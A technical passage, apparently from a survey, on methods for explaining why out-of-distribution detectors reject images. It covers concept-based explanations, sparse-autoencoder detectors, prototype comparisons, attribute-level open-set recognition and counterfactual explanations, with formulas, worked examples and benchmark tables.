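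$$J_{\text{sep}} = (\mu_{\text{out}}-\mu_{\text{in}})^\top S_w^{-1}(\mu_{\text{out}}-\mu_{\text{in}}).$$

The formula has the form of a squared Mahalanobis distance, where $S_w$ measures how much the concept scores vary within each group. The detector's decisions, right or wrong, determine the groups. This grouping is suitable for explaining the detector, but high separability is not evidence that the detector is accurate.

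The training procedure learns the concepts and the rebuilding network together by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log \hat p_y(x)\big] + \lambda_{\text{expl}} R_{\text{expl}} - \lambda_{\text{mse}} J_{\text{mse}} - \lambda_{\text{norm}} J_{\text{norm}} + \lambda_{\text{sep}} J_{\text{sep}},$$

where $\hat p_y(x)$ is the probability of the correct class computed from the rebuilt features. The $\lambda$ values set the weight of each of the other terms:

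- $R_{\text{expl}}$ rewards concepts that each match a consistent kind of image patch and do not duplicate one another.
- $J_{\text{mse}}$ is the average squared difference between the detector's original score and its score on the rebuilt features, for both known images and sample outliers.
- $J_{\text{norm}}$ is the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt features on known images.
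- $J_{\text{sep}}$ is the separability.

The $J_{\text{mse}}$ term partly makes up for the weakness of completeness, because it compares the scores image by image.

### Concepts for a classifier are not enough for its detector

With only the classification and $R_{\text{expl}}$ terms, the method is the same as an earlier one for explaining classifiers, which makes a useful baseline. Choi and colleagues compared the two on a network that recognises 50 kinds of animals with 92% accuracy. Their sample outliers were 30,000 everyday photographs from MSCOCO that showed none of these animals. They tested five detectors, including ODIN and Generalized ODIN, which build on the softmax score. The table shows detection completeness when the unknown images are scenes from Places365.

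| Detector | Concepts learned for the classifier alone | Full objective |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.774 | 0.960 |
| ODIN | 0.742 | 0.973 |
| Generalized ODIN | 0.769 | 0.971 |
| Energy | 0.671 | 0.943 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.715 | 0.961 |

The classifier-only concepts preserved at least 97.7% of the classifier's accuracy above chance, so they explained its labels well, but they were much worse at explaining the detectors. One likely reason is that a label depends only on which logit is largest, whereas the energy score depends on how large the logits are. Anyone who already has concepts for a classifier should therefore check their detection completeness before using them to explain a rejection.

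Adding the separability term lowered completeness for the energy detector from 0.965 to 0.943. The reported gains in separability are harder to interpret. They are median improvements over the classifier-only concepts, so those concepts should score 0 against themselves, but their published score for the softmax detector is 0.694. The full objective's score of 2.756 is still clearly higher, but it is not safe to read it as an exact multiple of the baseline.

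The unknown images in these tests were scenes and textures. None of the test collections consisted of unfamiliar animals, so the results don't show how well the concepts would explain why a detector rejected something as close to a known class as the fox.

### Dolphins, collies and a horse

To choose which concepts to display, Choi and colleagues rank them by Shapley value. The players are now concepts, and the payoff is the detection completeness $\eta^j$ for images that the classifier assigns to class $j$. With $m$ concepts, the value of $c_i$ is

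$$\sum_{C'\subseteq C\setminus\{c_i\}} \frac{\eta^j(C'\cup\{c_i\})-\eta^j(C')}{m\binom{m-1}{|C'|}},$$

which is the average gain in completeness from adding $c_i$ to a set of other concepts. Every image with the same predicted class gets the same ranking. It shows which concepts help to reproduce the detector's decisions for that class, but not how much each one changed the score of a particular image.

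For images classified as dolphins, the energy detector's two most important concepts were what the researchers called "dolphin-like skin" and "wavy surface of the sea". The detector accepted images whose concept scores were close to the usual dolphin profile and rejected images whose scores were very different. Choi and colleagues consider both concepts in line with human intuition, but the second describes the background. If the detector relies on it, as the bird classifier in the previous section relied on water, a dolphin in an aquarium could score lower because there are no waves.

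For collies, the key concepts were "furry dog skin" and "oval dog face". The detector accepted one image from the Places collection that the test counted as unknown. The image scored as high for furry dog skin as a typical collie, and it did show furry dog skin. Choi and colleagues call this an understandable mistake. It could equally be a problem with the test, which treats every image in a scene collection as unknown.

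In another case, the classifier labelled a horse "collie" and the detector rejected it, although horses were a known class. The profile showed that the horse lacked the usual collie features, but this did not explain why the system had failed to recognise a horse. Comparing the image with the horse profile was more useful, because the horse matched neither of that profile's key concepts, "round brown body" and "brown oval face of horse". A developer could respond by adding horses of other colours to the training set. Choi and colleagues found that classifier errors were the most common cause of detection failures, so it makes sense to check the profiles of other plausible classes as well as the predicted one.

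### Where the concepts and their names come from

The method needs sample outliers, and a different set might lead to different concepts. Choi and colleagues replaced the MSCOCO photographs with heavily altered versions of the training images. For the energy detector, completeness on Places365 barely changed, from 0.943 to 0.940. So the method does not need a large collection of real outliers, but the experiment did not test whether the same concepts appeared in the explanations.

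Training produces concepts as numbered vectors, and a person names each one after looking at the image patches that match it best. Putting more weight on separability during training makes naming harder. When the separability term was set high, the average match between the concepts and their closest patches fell to 0.768, below the 0.8 cut-off the researchers used for choosing patches to display. Many concepts would then have few examples to name them by, so a concept that separates accepted from rejected images very well may be one that nobody can describe.

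Even when a concept is easy to name, the name depends on the images used. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues studied methods that match a network's outputs to labelled concepts in a separate set of images (*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, 2022). Different sets led to very different explanations of the same network. In their studies with people, explanations with more than 32 concepts were much less useful. Showing only five, as in the dolphin chart, avoids overloading the reader but leaves out most of the concepts included in the completeness measure.

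Choi and colleagues did not test their explanations on users. They point out that such a test would be harder than for a classifier, because users would need a good idea of the whole range of known images to judge whether an image falls outside it. Another approach is to build named concepts into the detector from the start, as Rafiee Sevyeri, Sheth and colleagues (2023) do in *Transparent Anomaly Detection via Concept-based Explanations*.

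### Sparse autoencoders on several layers

Karmacharya and colleagues make concepts part of the detector. Their method, SAID (Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Detection), uses sparse autoencoders, which are networks that represent a layer's activity as features, only a few of which are active at once. SAID's encoder keeps the $k$ strongest features and sets the rest to zero, and the decoder must reconstruct the original activity from those $k$. Ideally, each feature then stands for a single recognisable thing.

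They train one autoencoder for each of several layers of a frozen ImageNet classifier, using only known images. For a vision transformer, each autoencoder has 2,048 features, of which 128 are active in the two earlier layers and 384 in the two later ones. For each known class $c$ and layer $l$, SAID stores the average feature list $\mu_{c,l}$. It compares a new image's list $z_l$ with the average for the predicted class $\hat c$, and averages the result over the set of layers $L$:

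$$S(x) = \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{l\in L}\frac{z_l\cdot\mu_{\hat c,l}}{\lVert z_l\rVert\,\lVert\mu_{\hat c,l}\rVert}.$$

This is the cosine similarity, which depends on the pattern of active features and ignores their overall strength.

Both missing and unexpected features lower this score. Suppose a layer has four features, for a dog's muzzle, fur, a dog's tail and catlike ears. The average dog has the values 2, 2, 2 and 0, and the fox has 2, 2, 0 and 2. Their similarity is 0.67. Restoring the tail would raise it to 0.87, and removing the ears instead would raise it to 0.82. An explanation of a SAID rejection should therefore list both the missing and the unexpected features.

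SAID's average AUROC over eight collections of unknown images was 0.924 with the transformer and 0.896 with ResNet-50. These averages include some easy collections, such as handwritten digits, where the transformer's AUROC was 0.986. On SSB-Hard, whose classes are close to ImageNet's, the transformer's AUROC was 0.726, and SAID accepted 84% of the unknown images when set to accept 95% of known ones. With ResNet-50, max logit did better than SAID on that collection (0.725 against 0.643). SAID therefore often accepts images from unknown classes that closely resemble known ones, such as the fox, which leaves no rejection to explain.

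Using several layers gave a higher AUROC on every collection than using the final layer alone. Textures and corrupted photographs were easiest to detect in earlier layers, while the unfamiliar objects in NINCO were easiest to detect in the last one.

### Labels written by another model

A vision-language model, GPT-5.5, names SAID's features. For each feature, it receives the known training images that activate the feature most strongly and describes what they have in common. Labels range from visual patterns, such as "grid or mesh-like patterns", to objects, such as "giant pandas".

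Karmacharya and colleagues then tested whether the labels fit new images. They used 200 known images from 40 classes, 200 images of unknown classes and 200 images with covariate shift, such as corrupted photographs. For each image, they took the three most active features in each layer and asked GPT-5.5 whether each feature's label could apply to the image. In every layer, the labels fit the known images more often than either other group, and the gap was larger in later layers.

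This is good evidence that the network's usual features describe OOD images less well, but it is weaker as evidence about rejections:

- The test grouped the images by the dataset they came from, not by whether SAID accepted or rejected them.
- The most active features are not necessarily the ones that lowered the score. A feature that should have been active and wasn't cannot appear among the top three.
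- The labels came from known images, so they were always likely to suit other known images better. The unknown collections included chest X-rays, for which ImageNet gives the labelling model little suitable vocabulary.
- The same model wrote the labels and judged them, so it could repeat its own mistakes.

Karmacharya and colleagues also warn against treating the layer pattern as a cause. If the labels first stop fitting in a late layer, the problem may have arisen there, or it may have started earlier and only become visible there. For instance, a pencil sketch of a dog could disturb the early texture features, which might make the later features for fur and muzzles fail. To find the cause, a researcher would have to correct the early features, rerun the rest of the network and see whether the later mismatch disappeared.

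### What a mismatched label tells a user

Suppose SAID rejects the fox, and one of the strongest features for that image has the label "giant pandas". The system may have mistaken the fox for a panda, but there are other possible explanations. The feature may respond to dark legs against paler fur, which the fox has, and mention pandas in its label only because its strongest examples in ImageNet were pandas. The feature may also be active only because each autoencoder always keeps the same number of features, so others take the place of the usual dog features when those are weak. Or the label may describe the feature poorly.

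*From Activation to Intervention* (2026) describes a way to check a feature's label. A model receives the label and predicts which of two images activates the feature more strongly. The benchmark uses 1,000 features and 5,000 pairs of images for each combination of dataset and network. If the labels are used to explain rejections, the pairs should include unknown images, because a label that predicts activation well on pandas and dogs might fail on foxes.

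Mismatched labels also reveal little about what an unknown object is. *Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026) tested ImageNet classifiers on pictures of rangoli, a South Asian decorative art, and on microscopy images, neither of which is an ImageNet class. Images of the same kind did not produce a stable pattern of activity, and the classifiers spread them over many unrelated labels. Two microscopy images could therefore get quite different lists of mismatched concepts. According to the paper, the networks may still extract useful features from such images but organise them less consistently.

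Another difficulty is that retraining the autoencoder can change the list of concepts. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) trained autoencoders on a large vision network, using the same general type as SAID's, which keeps the $k$ strongest features. Changing only the random starting point replaced roughly half the concepts. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise warns that two training runs on the same data may produce different concepts.

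Researchers disagree about how far they have solved this. *Archetypal SAE* proposed a more stable design, but *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) argues that the earlier paper's runs agreed because they shared the same starting values, so they could not show that different starting values lead to the same result. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) replaces the encoder with a separate optimisation for each image and reports 17.6% more consistent concepts than the average of six sparse autoencoders.

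A simple precaution for SAID would be to train several autoencoders and show only the concepts that appear in most of them. A mismatched label is most safely read as a sign that the network's familiar features describe the image poorly. SAID's published examples show only the active features. To find the missing ones, the user can check the class average, which SAID already stores.

### Weak features or unusual proportions

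*Sparsity as a Key* (Oh, Shin and Kim, April 2026) studied missing features more directly. It trained one sparse autoencoder on the summary vector that a vision transformer uses to choose a label. The autoencoder has 7,680 features, of which 128 are active for any given image. The paper averaged these features over each known class to get the class's activation profile.

The most active features of different classes hardly overlapped. The network labelled some unknown images from a collection of plants and animals as "plant pot". These images activated the main plant-pot features, but less strongly than real plant pots did, and they hardly activated the main features of rosehip, an unrelated class. This pattern held across several collections of unknown images and supports Dietterich and Guyer's familiarity hypothesis.

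The detector, however, measures something slightly different. It takes the features that are strongest in the predicted class and divides each one by their total, both for the image and for the class average. If $P_i$ and $Q_i$ are the resulting shares, the score is

$$D = \sum_i P_i \log\frac{P_i}{Q_i},$$

where higher means less familiar. Dividing by the total removes the overall strength. Suppose the average dog has values of 4, 4 and 2 for muzzle, fur and tail, and a fox has 2, 2 and 1. Every feature is at half strength, but the shares are the same, so the score is 0, the same as for a perfectly typical dog.

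If the fox instead has 4, 4 and 0, its shares are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, compared with the dog's 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The score is 0.22, which splits into 0.11 for the muzzle, 0.11 for the fur and 0 for the tail, even though the missing tail is the only difference. A chart of these terms would attribute the score to the two features that were normal. For this detector, it is better to show the two sets of shares side by side.

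On a vision transformer, the method had the lowest average FPR95 of the 13 methods compared, at 41%, and the second-highest AUROC, at 0.873. But Oh and colleagues did not work out what the individual features mean, which a user needs to know to understand the explanation. For example, their detector can show that feature 312 is missing, but not that feature 312 is a dog's tail.

### Comparing how concepts are used

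A feature can be active without affecting the label, so prototypical concept-based explanations (PCX) compare how much each concept contributed to the predicted class. *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2023), which introduced PCX, treats each unit in a layer as a concept, calculates its contribution by relevance propagation, and collects the contributions in a vector $\nu$. A class can have several typical patterns, such as flamingos standing in water and flamingos seen close up. PCX models each pattern as a bell-shaped cluster whose centre $\mu$ is a prototype, and scores an image by how likely its vector is under the clusters of the predicted class.

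The explanation is the difference $\nu-\mu$ from the nearest prototype. A positive value marks an overused concept and a negative value an underused one. In one example, the classifier relied more on water and less on the colour red than usual to recognise a flamingo. For each concept, the user sees training images that illustrate it and a map of where it was found.

NERO, the detector from Chhetri and colleagues, also compares relevance patterns with class averages. PCX is better suited to explaining a rejection than NERO's maps are, because it displays the concepts that differ most from the prototype.

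Using relevance also improved detection. In a test where the outliers came from other classes in the same animal family, a ResNet-18 reached an AUROC of 0.788 with relevance and 0.577 with maximum activations. In tests on unrelated collections, the results depended on the known classes. The table gives AUROCs averaged over three networks.

| Known classes | PCX | Energy | Maximum softmax probability | Mahalanobis |
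|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 bird species | 0.980 | 0.874 | 0.920 | 0.808 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.872 | 0.895 | 0.855 | 0.647 |
| 50 ImageNet classes | 0.991 | 0.996 | 0.959 | 0.843 |

These tests used one prototype per class, so the likelihood depends on a squared Mahalanobis distance between relevance vectors. Mayrhofer and Filzmoser's formula could divide that distance exactly among the concepts. The PCX display shows the plain difference $\nu-\mu$, which does not divide the distance, so a concept with a large bar may have had little effect on the score.

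Dreyer and colleagues also used PCX to explain a missed detection. A classifier labelled a blurry picture from an unrelated collection "Windsor tie", and PCX scored it as typical of that class. The most relevant concept was blur, which also mattered to one of the class's prototypes because many training photographs of ties had low resolution. The comparison with the class was accurate, but the class profile included blur, which is irrelevant to recognising a tie.

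Label errors can get into a profile in the same way. For one orange tabby, correctly classified as a "tiger cat", the nearest prototype was a tiger, because the training images for that class included many tigers. Known objects can also look unusual. PCX flagged a correctly classified ostrich standing behind a fence, because the fence concept was overused and concepts for the shape of the head were missing. The flag showed the user that the photograph was unusual, and the example images showed that the fence was the reason.

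An object can also stand out because a familiar concept is too strong. In *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management*, Heydari, Said and colleagues (2026) applied PCX to a system that finds cars in drone photographs of floods. When the system marked a roof window as a white car, PCX flagged the detection as an outlier, mainly because the concept "white vehicle side windows" was much stronger than in the nearest prototype. A user who saw that label beside the photograph could recognise the mistake at once. This is one example, and the paper doesn't report how often PCX catches such errors or wrongly flags real cars.

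## Recognition systems that state which attribute is unfamiliar

A designer can decide in advance which properties a recognition system must judge, so that a rejection comes with a reason such as "familiar shape, unfamiliar colour". When researchers instead extract concepts from a finished detector, they name the concepts afterwards, and the names may not describe them accurately.

### One decision per attribute

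*Multi-Attribute Open Set Recognition* (Saranrittichai, Mummadi and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that passes each image through a shared feature extractor and then through several heads, small networks that each handle one attribute. Each head returns a value, such as "red", and a confidence score. If the score is below a threshold, the system reports that attribute as unknown. For the fox, it might report a known body shape and an unknown coat colour. Training requires a label for every attribute of every image, and the attributes must not overlap, as texture and material would.

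The researchers test the stated reasons with an explainability matrix. With two attributes, there are four groups of images: both known, only the first unknown, only the second unknown, and both unknown. Each row of the matrix is a true group, each column is a predicted group, and each cell gives the percentage of the row's images that the system assigned to that column's group. A system that always identified the unfamiliar attributes correctly would have 100 in every diagonal cell. The AUROC of a single rejection score doesn't measure whether the reasons are correct, because a system could reject every digit of a new colour but wrongly report its shape as unfamiliar.

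When the training images covered every combination of attribute values, most test images fell on the diagonal. The researchers chose the thresholds that gave the best F-measure. Choosing them this way appears to require labelled unknown images, so a deployed system might do worse.

The stated reasons became unreliable when attributes were correlated in training. The table shows each head's AUROC, with the maximum softmax probability as the score, for coloured digits and for objects on plain coloured backgrounds.

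| Combinations in training | Digit shape | Digit colour | Object type | Background colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.789 | 0.850 | 0.674 | 0.973 |
| Two per value | 0.574 | 0.818 | 0.539 | 0.939 |
| One per value | 0.486 | 0.744 | 0.522 | 0.957 |

With one combination per value, every 3 might be red and every red digit a 3. The network then cannot learn from the labels that "3" refers to the shape, and it relies on colour, which is easier to detect. The system reported an unknown shape for every image. The middle row is more worrying because the object head became less confident when only the background was new, even though those combinations contain enough information to tell the attributes apart. With a separate network for each attribute, the AUROC for digit shape still fell from 0.833 to 0.485.

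The same thing happened with photographs of shoes labelled by type and material. The AUROC was 0.677 for type but 0.453 for material, and the best of the five methods reached only 0.519 for material. The material head's confidence fell when the type of shoe was new, but not when only the material was new, so a report of "unfamiliar material" could just mean that the type of shoe is unfamiliar.

### A broader category and a list of attributes

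Labelling every image with attributes is expensive. The system in *Learning Visual-Semantic Hierarchical Attribute Space for Interpretable Open-Set Recognition* (Xu and Xiang, 2025) can generate the attributes automatically. It labels an unfamiliar object "unknown" and adds a broader category and a list of attributes. For the fox, the output might be "unknown mammal with fur, pointed ears and a bushy tail".

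Xu and Xiang get the attributes by giving a multimodal language model, Qwen-VL-chat, photographs with their class names and collecting 100 descriptions per class. They group similar descriptions into clusters and treat each cluster as a yes-or-no attribute. They then drop the 20% of clusters whose descriptions agree least, along with attributes that very many or very few classes share. The network learns to predict both the class and the attributes.

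These attributes are assigned to the class, not to individual photographs. Every picture of a black-footed albatross counts as showing "a long, narrow wingspan", even if the bird has folded its wings. Another attribute of the species is "Wet and hairless nose with curved nostrils", which few photographs could show. The network may therefore learn to recognise the albatross and then list the attributes assigned to its species. If an unknown bird looks like an albatross, the network could list the albatross's attributes instead of the unknown bird's own.

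Adding the attributes raised the AUROC of the maximum softmax probability score from 0.810 to 0.817 for the harder of two sets of unknown birds and from 0.823 to 0.845 for aircraft, but lowered it from 0.857 to 0.842 for cars. These figures measure rejection and don't show whether the listed attributes were right. A direct test would compare the lists with expert labels. AWA2, one of the datasets, has such labels for 85 attributes of 50 animals, and ten of those animals served as unknown classes.

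The broader category shows how closely the object resembles the known classes. It also allows partial credit, since "unknown mammal" is a better answer for a fox than "unknown vehicle". *Ancestor Search* (2023), an earlier system of this kind, measures how close its answer is to the correct one in the hierarchy. However, *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition* (2024) found that training a network to follow a hierarchy helped it reject broadly different classes but had a limited effect when the unknown classes were close to known ones, as the fox is here.

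Hierarchies also need labels, though perhaps not many. *Semi-Supervised Hierarchical Open-Set Classification* (Wallin, Kahl and Hammarstrand, 2026) matched a fully supervised system with only 20 labelled images per class. A more basic problem is that a hierarchy may not follow appearance. Biologists place a dolphin closer to a dog than to a shark, so "unknown mammal" can be correct for a dolphin without describing anything the detector responded to.

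### Splitting the features of an object detector

An object detector must find objects as well as label them. Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing the Unknown*, built IPOW, which draws boxes around known and unknown objects and lists concepts for both. It starts from Faster R-CNN, a standard network that proposes regions and then classifies them, and splits each region's features into three parts:

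- Discriminative concepts separate the known classes. A language model names the one visual attribute that best distinguishes each pair of classes.
- Shared concepts are attributes that several known classes have, such as four legs. A language model supplies 100 of them and lists the classes that have each one. Training adds another 50, which have no names.
- Background concepts describe regions without objects. If they describe a region poorly, it probably contains an object.

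Training requires boxes and class labels for the known objects, but nobody has to label attributes by hand.

The discriminative concepts explain why networks commonly mistake unknown objects for known ones. If people and cats are the only known classes, the number of legs is enough to tell them apart, so the network may label an unknown horse "cat". Lv and colleagues found that unknown objects mislabeled as known activated the discriminative concepts much as real known objects did, but activated the shared concepts more weakly.

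IPOW therefore lowers the score of a class when its shared concepts are weak. If $p_j$ is the probability of class $j$ and $c_k$ are the activations of its $n_j$ shared concepts, the corrected score is

$$S_j = p_j\Big(\prod_k c_k\Big)^{0.8/n_j}.$$

Suppose the network gives the fox a probability of 0.9 for "dog", and the shared concepts for dogs have activations of 0.9 for four legs, 0.9 for fur, 0.8 for a long muzzle and 0.1 for hanging ears. The corrected score is 0.52. If the activation for hanging ears were 0.9, the score would be 0.81. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the reduction can be divided exactly among the concepts, and the lack of hanging ears accounts for 84% of it. This would be a good explanation of why the system did not accept the fox as a dog.

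The published examples instead list the concepts that were active, which answers a different question. The score for "unknown" is

$$S_{\text{unknown}} = \max(S_{\text{shared}}, S_{\text{background}})\,\big(1-\max_j S_j\big),$$

where $S_{\text{shared}}$ is the strongest shared activation and $S_{\text{background}}$ measures how poorly the background concepts describe the region. "Four legs" can show why the region looked like an object, but not why it wasn't a dog. If the background term is larger, or the strongest concept is one of the 50 without names, there is no named concept to report.

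The main benchmark adds known classes in stages. The table compares IPOW with CROWD, the previous best system at finding unknown objects.

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown objects found, IPOW | 50.1% | 41.9% | 46.3% |
| Unknown objects found, CROWD | 42.9% | 31.4% | 34.7% |
| Unknown objects labelled as known, IPOW | 3,648 | 1,460 | 1,126 |
| Unknown objects labelled as known, CROWD | 3,823 | 1,508 | 1,266 |

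In the first stage, adding the shared concepts raised the proportion of unknown objects found from 23.3% to 45.4%. The correction cut the number of unknown objects labelled as known from 6,264 to 3,648 and hardly changed how many the system found. When the known and unknown classes came from different broad groups, so that fewer attributes carried over, IPOW found 34.7% of unknown objects in the first stage. On aerial photographs it found 19.9%, compared with 2.8% for the basic detector.

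The correction depends on unknown objects lacking some of the listed attributes. If the language model listed only four legs, fur, a muzzle and a tail for dogs, a fox would pass as a dog. A dog behind a wall could be rejected because its legs are hidden. Lv and colleagues show their explanations only as example images and do not measure how often the listed concepts are correct or account for the decision.

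### Checking whether a class can accept the image

EGUR-A needs only class labels, not attributes. Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, designed it for unknown images that a classifier confidently gives a known label. The classifier proposes a class, and the system then checks whether the image has enough in common with that class to belong to it. It uses features from DINOv2, a large vision network.

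Four checks compare the image with the training images. The last column gives the most natural reading of a failure.

| Check | Measurement | A failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Support | Distance to the nearest training images of the proposed class | The image is new, or an unusual member of the class |
| Uniqueness | That distance divided by the distance to the closest other class | Two known classes fit about equally well |
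| Local consistency | Share of the nearest training images that belong to the class | The image lies where known classes mix |
| Prototype advantage | How much closer the class average is than the next one | Two known classes fit about equally well |

The system converts each check into a strength $s_j$ between 0 and 1, and the weakest one sets the local risk. A second term, $r_{\text{residual}}$, measures how far the image lies from the main directions of variation in all the known images. The total is

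$$r = \alpha\,(1-\min_j s_j) + (1-\alpha)\,r_{\text{residual}},$$

where a higher value counts towards rejection. The system chooses the weight $\alpha$ from known images alone.

The table covers only the unknown images to which the classifier gave a confidence of at least 0.9, and shows the share of them that each method accepted. All the methods rejected the same share of known images. ViM is an existing score that also uses the residual.

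| Dataset | Known images rejected | Maximum softmax probability | ViM | EGUR-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 41.1% | 26.1% | 24.6% | 19.8% |
| Aircraft | 69.8% | 32.6% | 9.7% | 7.1% |
| ImageNet, hard unknowns | 23.8% | 84.7% | 36.0% | 33.6% |

EGUR-A does best on all three, but it rejects many known images. In an equal mix of known and unknown aircraft, about 43% of the images it rejected would show known aircraft. On the birds, its AUROC over all unknown images was 0.806, compared with 0.852 for maximum softmax probability.

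The two terms can serve as a partial explanation because they add up to the quantity that the system compares with its threshold, so a user can see how much each one contributed. The separate checks could also distinguish the blurred cat or dog, which should fail the uniqueness check, from an image far from every known class, which fails the support check. A display could also include the nearest training images, since the support check already finds them.

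However, neither term identifies a visual attribute. "Too far from the known dogs," for example, gives no information about the fox's tail. For the ImageNet test, the system also put 80% of the weight on the residual, which measures only how much an image differs from the known images in general.

The four strengths have different scales, so the weakest check isn't necessarily the most unusual one. An image at a distance of 8 from the dog average and 10 from the cat average has a prototype advantage of 0.2. The strength of that check can't exceed 0.2, even if 0.2 is normal for dogs. An explanation should compare each check with its usual range among accepted images of the class. Chen and colleagues tested the terms as a detector but not as explanations.

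### Novelty outside the list

These systems can report only attributes that someone defined or the network learned. If the only heads are for body shape and coat colour, a fox with a familiar shape and colour but an unfamiliar tail passes both, and the system cannot report the tail.

A concept bottleneck model computes a list of concept values from the image and bases its decision only on that list. *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) builds an anomaly detector this way, using yes-or-no concepts that a vision-language model labels. A defect that changes none of the concept values cannot affect the decision, so the detector misses it.

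*Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) warns that when the two parts of such a model train together, a concept's activation can carry information about the label that is unrelated to the concept's name. For example, a value for "four legs" might partly mean "dog", so the system could detect the fox's unfamiliar tail and report it as a problem with the legs.

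A longer list of attributes helps only up to a point. IPOW found fewer unknown objects when Lv and colleagues increased the shared concepts from 100 named and 50 unnamed to 150 named and 100 unnamed. It may be better to run a general detector alongside the attributes, so the system can report that an image is unfamiliar but that no listed attribute explains why. Developers could then look for patterns among those images. *Reason and Discovery* (2025) sorts rejected images into groups that may be new categories. If one group contained foxes, developers might add "brush-like tail" to the list.

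### Naming the object is a different task

A vision-language model may name the fox, but the name does not explain the rejection. The max-logit detector rejected the first fox and the softmax detector accepted it, yet the correct name is "fox" in both cases because it doesn't depend on the detector.

A correct name helps show whether the rejection was right, which a saliency map cannot do. If the name is "fox" and the known classes don't include foxes, the rejection was right. But the name may be wrong, particularly if the model has to choose from a list. *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, by Miller, Suenderhauf and colleagues, found that vision-language models often give objects outside the list one of the listed names, and that adding more names did not solve the problem. A model can also answer an open question such as "What is the object in the image?" *On Large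 Multimodal Models as Open-World Image Classifiers* (2025) found that this worked better than matching images to text without a fixed list, but not as well as choosing from fixed categories.

Describing an object and identifying it are also separate skills. Qwen-VL-chat, which generated the attributes Xu and Xiang used, picked the right class for only 24.7% of the birds and 8.1% of the aircraft, even when given all the class names. It dates from 2023, and newer models would probably do much better.

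A fluent description can make users too trusting. *Believing without Seeing*, by He, Srinivasan and colleagues, cites earlier findings that explanations easily convince people that a model's wrong answers are right. Among other remedies, it proposes scoring how faithful an explanation is to the image. Such a score is useful, but it doesn't measure whether the explanation gives the detector's reason for rejecting the image. "An orange animal with a bushy tail" describes the fox accurately even if the detector rejected the photograph because of the grass.

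*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2026) comes closer to what is needed to explain a rejection. Its method isolates the features that mattered to a classifier's decision, then turns them into text. To explain a rejection, the method would have to start from the features that lowered the detector's score, including any that were missing.

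## Showing what change would have led to acceptance

Instead of describing the features that lowered the score, an explanation can show an altered image that the detector would have accepted. This is a counterfactual for the rejection. If the detector has score $S$ and threshold $\tau$, the usual aim is to find the smallest change that reaches the threshold:

$$\min_{x'}\; d(x,x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad S(x')\ge\tau,$$

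where $d$ measures the size of the change from the original image $x$ to the altered image $x'$. If $d$ adds up the absolute differences, the solution tends to change a few values and leave the rest alone.

The fox scored 4.0, and the threshold was 6. The table shows the effect of replacing its contributions, part by part, with those of an average accepted dog.

| Parts replaced | Dog logit | Decision |
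|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | Reject |
| Snout | 4.5 | Reject |
| Ears | 5.5 | Reject |
| Tail | 6.0 | Accept |
| Ears and snout | 6.0 | Accept |

If $d$ counts the replaced parts, the smallest change is to give the fox a dog's tail. The max-logit map could not have shown this, because it was nearly dark on the tail. Even a map that marked the tail would not show whether it should be thinner or a different colour, or how much change would be enough. A counterfactual shows both and takes the threshold into account. With a threshold of 5.5, a dog's ears would also have been enough.

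The result for the ears is informative too, since the detector would reject the fox even if it had a dog's ears. Artelt and Hammer propose explanations of this kind, called semifactuals, in *Even if* (2022). Their method looks for a large change to a few features that leaves the input rejected and the system no less certain about it. It can then find other semifactuals that change different features. They point out that a semifactual can show a user which changes are not worth trying, but that someone could also use it to persuade the user that nothing would help.

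### Rejections by prototype-based classifiers

Artelt, Brinkrolf and colleagues, in *Explaining Reject Options of Learning Vector Quantization Classifiers* (2022), computed counterfactuals for classifiers that store a few typical examples, or prototypes, of each class and give an input the label of the nearest one. They covered three rejection rules. The first uses relative similarity:

$$r(x)=\frac{d_- - d_+}{d_- + d_+},$$

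where $d_+$ is the distance to the nearest prototype and $d_-$ the distance to the nearest prototype of any other class. With distances of 4 and 6, the score is 0.2. If the threshold is 0.5, the rival prototype has to be at least three times as far away as the nearest one. The second rule uses the distance to the boundary between the two classes, and the third uses the highest class probability.

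For the first two rules, the method takes each prototype in turn, finds the smallest change that leads to acceptance with that prototype as the nearest, and keeps the smallest of these changes. Standard solvers can solve each of these smaller problems efficiently. The probability rule is harder, so the method uses an approximation that still guarantees acceptance but may change more than necessary.

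The tests used four tables of measurements: the chemistry of wines, breast cancer samples, blood tests for liver fibrosis, and screening data from pregnancies. To check the explanations, the researchers added noise to a random 30% of the features and selected the inputs that the system accepted before the noise but rejected after it. A good counterfactual should change the noisy features. A separate test counted how many features the counterfactuals changed. The ranges cover the averages for the four datasets.

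| Rejection rule | Share of all features changed | Share of noisy features found |
|---|---|---|
| Relative similarity | 24–44% | 96–100% |
| Distance to the boundary | 12–22% | 45–72% |
| Highest class probability | 70–97% | 75–100% |

The results for relative similarity are the most convincing, because the counterfactuals changed nearly all the noisy features but fewer than half of all features. The high figures for the probability rule are much weaker evidence, since a counterfactual that changes almost every feature will include the noisy ones anyway. The lower figures for the boundary rule are not necessarily failures. In the breast cancer data, 9 of the 30 features were noisy, so a counterfactual that changes four features can include at most 44% of the noisy ones, but correcting those four may be enough for acceptance.

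The boundary rule can also accept a very strange input, as the support vector machine did when it labelled one "airplane". A counterfactual for this rule can therefore show why an input was ambiguous, but not much about whether it was novel.

In *Model Agnostic Local Explanations of Reject* (2022), Artelt, Visser and Hammer describe a version that works with any classifier and rejection rule. It generates inputs similar to the rejected one, records which of them the system rejects, and fits a small decision tree to the results. The counterfactual is the smallest change that alters the tree's decision. They tested it on the same four datasets with three other kinds of classifier, using a rule that rejects an input if even the best-fitting label fits unusually badly compared with held-out examples.

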